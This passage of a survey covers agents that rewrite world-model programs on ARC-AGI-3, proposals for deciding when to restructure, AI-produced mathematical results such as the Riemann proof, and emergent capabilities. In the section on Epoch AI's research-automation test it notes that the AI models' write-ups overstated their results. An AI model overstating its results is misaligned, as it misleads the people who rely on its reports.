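An agent can also write its whole world model as a program and rewrite that program when observations contradict it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, how the game works or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a baseline from first-time human players, and 100% means it completed every level in no more actions than the baseline.

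*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. In Schema, a language model decides which objects and variables to track and writes a program that describes how each action changes them. The model tests the program against the record of play, uses it to plan, and revises it as new observations arrive.

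Suppose an agent's program contains the rule that a blue square moves one cell with each key press. The program predicts the first 30 moves correctly. On move 31 the square crosses a yellow cell, and a grey bar on the other side of the grid disappears. The agent could add an exception for move 31, which would make the program agree with the whole record but predict nothing new. Or it could leave the movement rule unchanged and add a variable, "has key", that becomes true when the square touches yellow, and a rule that grey bars vanish when it is true. This version predicts what will happen when the square touches other yellow cells, so the agent can test it by moving the square to one.

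Adding such a variable is a structural change triggered by a failed prediction. The agent chooses which variable to add, whereas the designers of cascade-correlation decided the form of every new unit. But any general programming language can already express "has key", and the model's pretraining data included text about keys and doors. The agent is therefore searching a vast space of possible variables that others fixed, and its pretraining guides the search.

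Chu and colleagues argue that revising the laws in a world model ultimately requires symbols, because one can inspect and edit a written rule directly, while changing a network's architecture has unpredictable effects on what it learns. Schema's results fit this argument, though a neural network with fixed weights still generates the rules.

### How well agents discover unknown rules

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to the maximum within nine months. The organisers keep the "semi-private" games back, whereas anyone can play the public ones. The figures up to July come from Zeng and colleagues, and those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

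| Date (2026) | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.33% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema | Public | 95.35% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Schema | Public | about 99% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
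| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |

NVIDIA (2026) also used its own harness to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with its reasoning preserved. The winning entry in the separate competition for systems that anyone can run offline scored 72.56%.

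Comparisons within one model are the most informative. At the same "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only notes, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests, at less than half the cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining its reasoning and compressing long conversations. The early failures were therefore partly failures of memory, since an agent that loses its model of the game has to rebuild it, however good it is at revising one.

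The stored model can be a set of files instead of a single program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that uses short series of actions to test hypotheses about a game, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

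These results show that agents can work out unfamiliar rules and act on them at least as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed it describing the games in logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track them, even though its harness did nothing more than preserve notes or reasoning. The scores do not measure how often an agent replaced its frame, because an agent that starts with the right objects and variables needs only small corrections. To find out, one would have to go through successive versions of the agent's world model and count the revisions that introduced a new variable.

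### Deciding when to restructure

In these games, the language model decides when a rule needs more than a small repair. Two proposals from 2026 are attempts to base that decision on an explicit test.

Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, suggests that a system should allow changes to its structure only after signs of trouble have accumulated. At each step it measures how badly its internal activity is going, on a scale B from 0 to 1, and updates a running total called stress:

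Z ← (1 − λ)Z + λB

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the system may change its connections once Z exceeds 0.5. One bad step (B = 1) raises Z from 0 to 0.1, and Z then falls back toward 0. Seven bad steps in a row raise it to 0.52, which is enough to allow a change. The system therefore changes its connections only when a disturbance lasts.

Ran simulated this in a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other. Activity counts as bad if it is unusually slow and fails to settle into a consistent pattern. When the gate opens, the connections shift towards the correlations in recent activity, and these changes themselves add to the stress. In the simulation, stress repeatedly built up, the gate opened, and stress fell over the next few hundred steps. When Ran allowed changes all the time, the connections drifted continuously and no distinct episodes appeared.

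The simulation does not show that restructuring helped. The stable periods are guaranteed because the gate blocks all changes between episodes. The gate opens near peaks in stress, and stress is likely to fall after a peak whatever the system does. A control in which the gate opened but the connections stayed the same would have tested whether restructuring made a difference. The network also has no task, no training data and nothing to predict, so the simulation cannot show that the changes improved a model. The number of units stays fixed throughout. Using stress to decide when a working AI system should change its architecture remains a proposal.

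A follow-up paper, *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (Ran, 2026), argues that a system that keeps switching between modes of operation for internal reasons cannot, in general, steadily reduce a single quantity, because a system in which some quantity always falls cannot keep returning to its earlier states. This is a reasonable point about endless switching, but a system can replace a bad model with a better one without switching endlessly. Cascade-correlation, for example, adds hidden units to its network even though it aims to reduce error throughout training.

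In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, Olivieri and Hernández (2026) instead look for a theory that needs different settings in different contexts. For example, the everyday rule for adding speeds, w = u + v, can be given an adjustable factor k, so that w = k(u + v). At low speeds the best value of k is 1. If u and v are both 80% of the speed of light, relativity gives w = 97.6%, so k has to be 0.61. With both speeds at 40%, k = 1 predicts 80% and k = 0.61 predicts 49%, but the right answer is 69%. No single k fits all these cases, so the law needs a new form.

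The same test reveals the missing feature in the product example. The best weight on x₁ is +1 when x₂ is +1, and −1 when x₂ is −1. But a system would detect this only if it tried splitting its data by the value of x₂.

Olivieri and Hernández combine this kind of disagreement with the errors in each context, violations of known constraints, failure to recover the old theory where it used to work, and a cost for new concepts. They tested the score on 30 cases from six areas of physics. In half of them an adjustment to the old theory was enough, and in the other half the theory needed something new, such as a maximum speed. Each case came with three to five candidate changes, and the one with the lowest score won:

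| Ranking by | Intended change chosen | Right type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the new context only | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Full score | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Full score without the disagreement term | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The full score is thus no better than the error alone at finding the intended change. It always distinguishes an adjustment from an extension, but this advantage is based on three cases. The researchers supplied the candidates, including the right one, and set the penalties. No AI agent took part. The researchers demonstrated a way to choose between theories that someone has already written down, and left generating new ones for future work.

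### When nothing seems to fail

A system that looks for a better description only when its predictions fail may never look for one. *When the Map Stops Fitting the Territory* gives the example of someone who has learned to win a video game by collecting coins and then tries a similar game. In the new game, coins still raise the score, but something else determines who wins. The player keeps collecting coins and finds each one where expected, so nothing appears to go wrong until the end, when the player learns there was a better way to play.

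This objection depends on what the player predicts. If the player expected to win and lost, there was a prediction error, though it came late and is hard to trace to its cause. The objection is stronger if the player wins slowly, because every prediction then comes true and neither cascade-correlation nor a disagreement between contexts would prompt a change. The program with an exception for move 31 has the same weakness, because it reproduces the entire record but doesn't capture the rule behind it.

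DreamCoder partly avoids this problem because it looks for shorter descriptions even when its programs work. An agent could similarly use some of its actions to test alternatives to a model that has not yet failed. These tests take effort, and a preference for shorter descriptions helps only if the system can generate a better one.

*When the Map Stops Fitting the Territory* also raises the problem of a regress. A system needs some frame in which to judge its frames, and it might have to revise that one too. In working systems, the regress stops at a criterion the designers chose, such as training error, description length or agreement with the record of play. A system that judged its models of the second game by how many coins they helped it collect would keep rejecting the model that would let it win.

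## Have AI systems produced new concepts in science and mathematics?

An agent that adds the variable "has key" to its model of a puzzle game has revised that model, but people already had the concept of a key. Producing a concept that nobody had before is harder. Since the summer of 2026, AI has solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so there is now a good deal of evidence on whether it can produce new concepts.

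### What would count as a new concept

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished "normal science" from scientific revolutions. Most of the time, researchers do normal science, solving puzzles within a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions that Kuhn called a paradigm. Some results, called anomalies, resist every attempt to fit them into the paradigm. If anomalies accumulate, the field may enter a crisis and adopt another paradigm, which changes its concepts as well as its theories. For instance, astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Copernicus reclassified the Earth as a planet and no longer counted the Sun as one, a change that astronomers could not have made by adjusting the sizes of the circles in Ptolemy's model.

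Scientists cannot tell from an anomaly alone whether to keep a theory or replace it. In the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and looked for an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and nobody could explain the discrepancy until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

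Kuhn's account fits mathematics less well, because new mathematical theories rarely show that old theorems are false. Mathematicians usually introduce new concepts through definitions. A group, for example, is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. The definition combines simple ingredients, yet it lets mathematicians treat the symmetries of a crystal and the rearrangements of an equation's solutions in the same way. So a concept can be new even if it combines old ones. A better test is whether it makes other problems easier to state or solve. To credit an AI system with a concept, one also has to check that the concept did not come from the training data or the person who gave the instructions.

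### Why good predictions can preserve old concepts

Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that current AI is poorly suited to changing paradigms, because most systems learn by reducing their prediction error on data whose variables people chose in advance. In the nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, and blamed bad air that collected in low places. The low districts were in fact closer to contaminated river water. A model trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but it would not have arrived at a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

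Djajadikerta sees the same limit in recent systems. In 2023, Google DeepMind's network GNoME found 2.2 million new materials, but most came from swapping elements within known types of crystal. Systems that automate whole research projects have to evaluate their own ideas, often by simulated peer review or by agreement with established results. A change of framework would probably score badly on both. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, likewise calls AI's capacity for paradigm shifts unproven.

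Sometimes prediction error gives no basis for choosing between frameworks. Late nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, but Michelson and Morley's experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, while Einstein did without it. Both theories initially fitted the known data about equally well. Einstein's proved more fruitful and led, for example, to the equivalence of mass and energy.

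Djajadikerta overstates the sceptical argument by claiming that a model trained on breeders' records would never discover the gene, because a hidden variable can improve predictions of visible ones. Suppose each pea plant carries two copies of a factor, A or a, and has white flowers if both copies are a and purple flowers otherwise. Crossing two Aa plants produces AA, Aa, aA and aa equally often, so three quarters of the offspring are purple. If these purple plants fertilise themselves, a third of them (AA) have no white offspring, and a quarter of the offspring of the rest are white. A model that uses only a plant's own colour predicts the average, one sixth white offspring, for every purple plant, which is wrong for both kinds. Adding a hidden variable that distinguishes the two kinds removes the error. Mendel inferred his factors from counts like these without ever seeing a gene, although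 he had chosen his crosses to make the pattern stand out.

Scientists also recombine existing ideas, so doing this doesn't distinguish AI from them either. By Djajadikerta's own account, Darwin drew on Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. Jeannot points out that language models are well placed to make such connections between fields, because they train on the vocabulary of every discipline at once.

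### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate prediction leads a network to a deeper theory. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions of the next position accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in systems it had not seen.

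Kepler could also predict orbits, from their geometry. Newton explained them by a force between the planet and the Sun,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had formed anything similar, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict this force. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them containing the inverse square of the distance. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led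 to Newton's law every time.

So a network can predict orbits extremely well without using Newton's concept of force on related tasks. But several features of the experiment made that concept hard to find. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, because the mass cancels out when the force is divided by it to get the acceleration. The network therefore had little information about the mass, which it needed, whereas the comparison model received the mass directly.

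The positions were also recorded coarsely. Vafa and colleagues divided a range of 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 steps of about 0.014 AU each. A straight line through two successive weekly positions of the Earth misses the third by about 0.015 AU, or roughly one step, because the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path. At three times that distance from the Sun, the gap is a ninth as large and mostly disappears in the rounding. Half of the sequences recorded positions only every six months. Fitting the shape of a whole orbit was therefore much easier than detecting a force from one position to the next.

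The data also contained no anomalies, because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, and without that pull Kepler's ellipses are exact. Newton's theory would have been more compact and more useful for other tasks, but it would not have predicted these orbits any better.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced an incorrect board with exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. Its earlier training to predict moves had not required it to tell such boards apart.

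A different architecture can help. Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data with a graph neural network, which represents objects and the relations between them. But Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it had a large part of his framework from the start. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity did not emerge in the transformer. It links the world model a transformer learns with the transformer's inductive biases, which are the kinds of pattern it tends to assume when the data leave several possibilities open.

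### Discoveries that a model has not read about

A language model that explains relativity has read about it, so its explanation doesn't show that it could have formed the idea itself. A fairer test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery, give it the evidence available at the time, and see whether it reaches the new idea.

Such a test is easy to spoil. A book catalogued under 1890 may be a later edition with a new preface, or a scan with modern notes. The questions can also reveal the answer. An experimenter who picks out Michelson and Morley's result from everything that puzzled physicists in 1900, and asks whether light really needs a medium, has already told the model which result matters and which assumption to doubt. And a grader who knows the answer may read it into a vague reply. One control would be to include cases like Uranus, where the old theory was right. A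 model that recommends a new theory of gravity for both Uranus and Mercury has not worked out when a new theory is needed.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a comparable test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two AI models were asked to invent a method for training AI models that would match one people had recently developed, which the two had not seen. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had reduced an error rate from 50% to 40%, for example, the models' methods would have reduced it to 48.5% and 49.8%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

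Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was invention. The test becomes harder to run with each new generation of models, because the target method has to be more recent than their training data.

These are weak results for invention in an experimental field, but they come from only one target method and two models. A low score could also reflect a poor choice of experiments rather than a lack of ideas. With open problems in mathematics, a model is unlikely to have read the answer, and a computer can check a formal proof.

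### Old techniques in new places

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of computing each.

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 autumn results, or 21%. This goes against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might require more searching than insight. In August, Gowers (2026) had noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved with counterexamples, although it could also prove difficult theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) looked at the 300 open problems that papers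 mention most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on them, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the 100 most mentioned problems, 32 were solved within six months.

However, we can infer little about new concepts from the share of counterexamples, because a counterexample may need a construction that nobody had imagined, and a general theorem can follow from familiar methods. One problem Gowers discusses is whether there is a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Mathematicians had looked for such a group for years, and OpenAI's model constructed the first.

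Specialists who recognise the ingredients of a proof can better judge its novelty. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, who has a favourite technique of replacing a manifold, a curved space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, another field. Two of OpenAI's solutions use this technique, and papers by Sauer and others that built on it, to solve problems that Sauer considers as different as they could be. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". Humans developed the technique, so the solutions are a new use of an existing concept. But Sauer also repeats a common saying among mathematicians, that each of them has only a few tricks and uses them again and again.

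Aaronson (2026) goes further in *The Mathocalypse* and credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood these ideas could use them for all sorts of new things. If so, some of the ideas would pass the test of reuse, but that is still a forecast. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to tell how much direction the model received.

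### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis even the best possible one needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero, so adding 1/c variables doubles this minimum, however large the problem. The new algorithms break this limit because, as n grows, their exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n.

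Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that a Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, on 26 October. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could therefore rework the ideas quickly, which suggests that the ideas can be reused.

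Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they have now lost that support. For this part of the field, the refutation is more like one of Kuhn's anomalies than a new paradigm, because it removes an assumption that organised people's work but does not by itself provide another way to explain why some problems are hard.

### Where the ideas in the Riemann proof came from

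The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous problem that AI has helped to solve. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, in which one has to bound the number N of solutions to an equation. In its simplest form, the method constructs a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution with multiplicity m, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A nonzero polynomial has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

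mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

If D is 1,000, a multiplicity of 10 lowers the bound from 1,000 solutions to 100.

This is hard to transfer to the primes because one cannot differentiate whole numbers, so multiplicity has no obvious meaning for them. Alpöge thought of combining two ideas from a simplified case and guided the work to the right counterpart of that case. Claude then went well beyond him by suggesting, for primes up to X, a chain of √X theta lifts, each imitating the effect of multiplicity. Theta lifts are an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another.

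In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, and compares Claude's approach to the search Deep Blue used to win at chess. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, generated the atlas automatically. It estimates how many fields a proof draws on and how often a step in one field depends on a step in another. This evidence doesn't rule out a new concept, because a proof can use only familiar fields and still define something new within them, as the inventors of groups did with sets and operations.

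Alpöge and Claude together produced a reasonable candidate for a new concept, a chain of theta lifts that plays the role of multiplicity. It is too early to say whether it will help with other problems. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A version produced five days later has 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to see which ideas matter. Rubinstein is writing a guide for readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that lists the published results the proof uses. This list will help mathematicians separate the proof's new ideas from results that were already known.

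### Who develops the ideas

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published by Tao (2026), is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They refer to "AI-conceived ideas" and do not deny that AI has ideas, but they object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies' hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods, and that without mathematicians to develop them, the ideas will never become "fully alive".

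In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

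Both sides leave open whether AI can choose the questions as well as answer them. In another reaction collected by Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Mathematicians had already posed the problems in OpenAI's release. In Kuhn's terms, solving them is normal science, however creative the solutions are.

Aaronson mentions that people might leave it to AI models to understand and apply the ideas, so a concept could be in regular use before any person had grasped it. One could test for such a concept by giving a model the same unsolved problems with and without the definitions from an earlier AI proof. If the definitions made the problems much easier to solve, and a list of the older results behind the definitions did not, that would be strong evidence of a new concept.

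## Can sudden changes in capability be predicted?

Developers can often predict a language model's average error before they train it. It is much harder to predict whether the model will be able to do a particular task, such as adding long numbers, and harder still to predict when in training the ability will appear. Abilities that appear abruptly as model size or training increases are called emergent capabilities, and a smooth fall in average error gives little warning of them.

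### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. Typically, models did no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, and then did much better:

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
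| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

When the largest GPT-3 model failed the last of these tests, its developers suspected the architecture and suggested a different one. PaLM later passed without that change because it was bigger. However, Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could also give a smaller model such an ability.

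They also noticed a possible flaw in their evidence. On six of the tasks, the models' probabilities for the correct answers improved steadily while their scores stayed flat.

### Scoring a ten-digit answer

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring usually creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors on different digits are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores p¹⁰:

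| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average error per digit (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.22 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.01 |

Between the second and third rows, accuracy per digit rises by 15 percentage points and accuracy on whole answers by 49. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half of its digits right answers about one sum in 1,000 correctly, so on 100 sums it will probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

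Errors in real sums are not independent, because one wrong carry can spoil several digits. If a model got either every digit right or every digit wrong, 80% accuracy per digit would mean 80% accuracy on whole answers, and the jump would disappear. The formula still described GPT-3 fairly well. Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers.

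Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while its most probable wrong option stays at 0.32, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Google's LaMDA models showed sudden gains on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score instead. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the model's probability of "yes" and the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no).

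They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it shows which rules people saw jumps under but not how many of those jumps vanish under a different rule.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Some sudden improvements remain even when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. By both measures, models still began to improve only once their average error in pretraining had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other examples, including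 modular arithmetic, questions about the chemical elements and some translation tasks.

A jump that the scoring explains may still matter, because someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs whole answers to be right. In principle, one can predict such a jump by extrapolating the accuracy per digit and raising it to the tenth power. But small errors in the extrapolation grow. A model that gets 94% of digits right answers 54% of sums correctly, and one that gets 96% right answers 66%. One also has to know in advance which smooth quantity to extrapolate, which is easy for sums but much harder for writing a working program.

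### From average error to a particular ability

A smooth average can hide many sudden changes. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills to learn, and each reduces its error by 0.001 when the model learns it. If the model learns them at different times, its total error falls almost smoothly, even though it learns each skill suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, in which models first learn the skills that are useful most often in the data.

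One can try to get from the average to a single ability by fitting a curve to small models. A common choice is

y = a × exp(cx) + b

where x is a model's average error on some sample of text, y is its score on the task, and a, b and c are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend.

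The choice of text sample can reverse a comparison. When Lourie and colleagues measured x on web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve faster on one question-answering task than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. When they measured x on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. The set-up of the test also matters. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed an irregular path in one study and a clean curve in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

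Some of these failures come from how the studies were done rather than from the abilities themselves. Scores on one test showed no trend in a study whose models were fairly similar in quality, but a clearer trend in one with a wider range of quality. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law when researchers control the training closely, but departs from it when they compare models built in different ways.

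Researchers can sometimes predict a jump in ability by fine-tuning small models on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and how much weaker depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Snell and colleagues used this relationship to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without fine-tuning. That range is useful but short compared with the gap between the two GPT-3 models in the table of emergent abilities, which differ in computing power by a factor of about 13.

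### Runs that differ only in their random start

All these forecasts assign one level of ability to each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 networks at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks handling the longer sums well and others failing.

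When training runs either succeed or fail, scores can jump as networks grow even if the chance of success rises gradually. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and a larger network raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score over many runs rises from 36% to 54%, but the typical score goes from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains only one network of each size, as is usual for large models, could easily see a jump, no change, or even a decline.

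The two groups did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because they also showed up in the probabilities that the networks gave to the right answers. Zhao and colleagues found the same in two other settings:

- They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some still failed and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them got about that far. A model three times larger got there every time with only 10%.
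- They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. With three layers, most of the 80 networks scored around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

The Qwen experiment shows a model relearning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is narrower than acquiring the knowledge. Size also sets some limits. In the addition task, no network succeeded until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer. But a network may need to be much larger than the minimum before it is likely to succeed.

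*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear within a training run. The study used Pythia language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size and copies saved throughout the 143,000 training steps. The tasks were to finish a repeated string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

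Larger models acquired these abilities earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs of the same size. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to finish the string, but some smaller models never did. Most models of about 124 million parameters still could not pick out the recipient at the end of training. The probability of the right answer typically stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between two saved copies of a model, so scoring does not explain the sudden change either.

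Van der Wal and colleagues, however, found that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different runs, though a few runs differ substantially, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Baherwani and colleagues may have found a wider spread partly because they tested a single example of each task. They found that one model can master different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples would probably vary less.

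### The difficulty of knowing where to look

Baherwani and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is learning which few earlier tokens the attention heads should use. To finish a repeated string, for instance, a model needs previous-token heads and copying heads, which together perform induction.

To test this, they took the first saved copy of a model that could do a task and the copy just before it, which could not. They ran the earlier copy with the later one's attention patterns in up to 16 heads, without changing its weights. This recovered most of the improvement, which shows that the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed. Because the test covers only a short stretch of training, it doesn't show how long that had been true. The researchers had also picked the 16 heads because those heads raised the probability of the right answer most.

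Researchers could study the search itself in an artificial task. A transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether a particular small set of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. This is the same function as the product of several inputs in the earlier examples, but written with 0 and 1 instead of +1 and −1. The error stayed nearly flat for long stretches of training, and each sudden drop came when the network learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs.

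The task was hardest when about half of the 16 inputs mattered. This is consistent with the number of possible combinations, since there are 16 ways to choose one input, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and one way to choose all 16. With eight relevant inputs, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

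Longer inputs had a similar effect in a second task, in which each new cell of a pattern depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the network again failed to improve in 10,000 steps, but with the nudge it started to improve after about 100. Extra attention heads helped in both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. That would help explain why larger language models acquire abilities sooner and more reliably. But Baherwani and colleagues did not test language models with more than a billion parameters, and acknowledge that more sophisticated abilities might depend on other factors.

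### When internal and visible changes come apart

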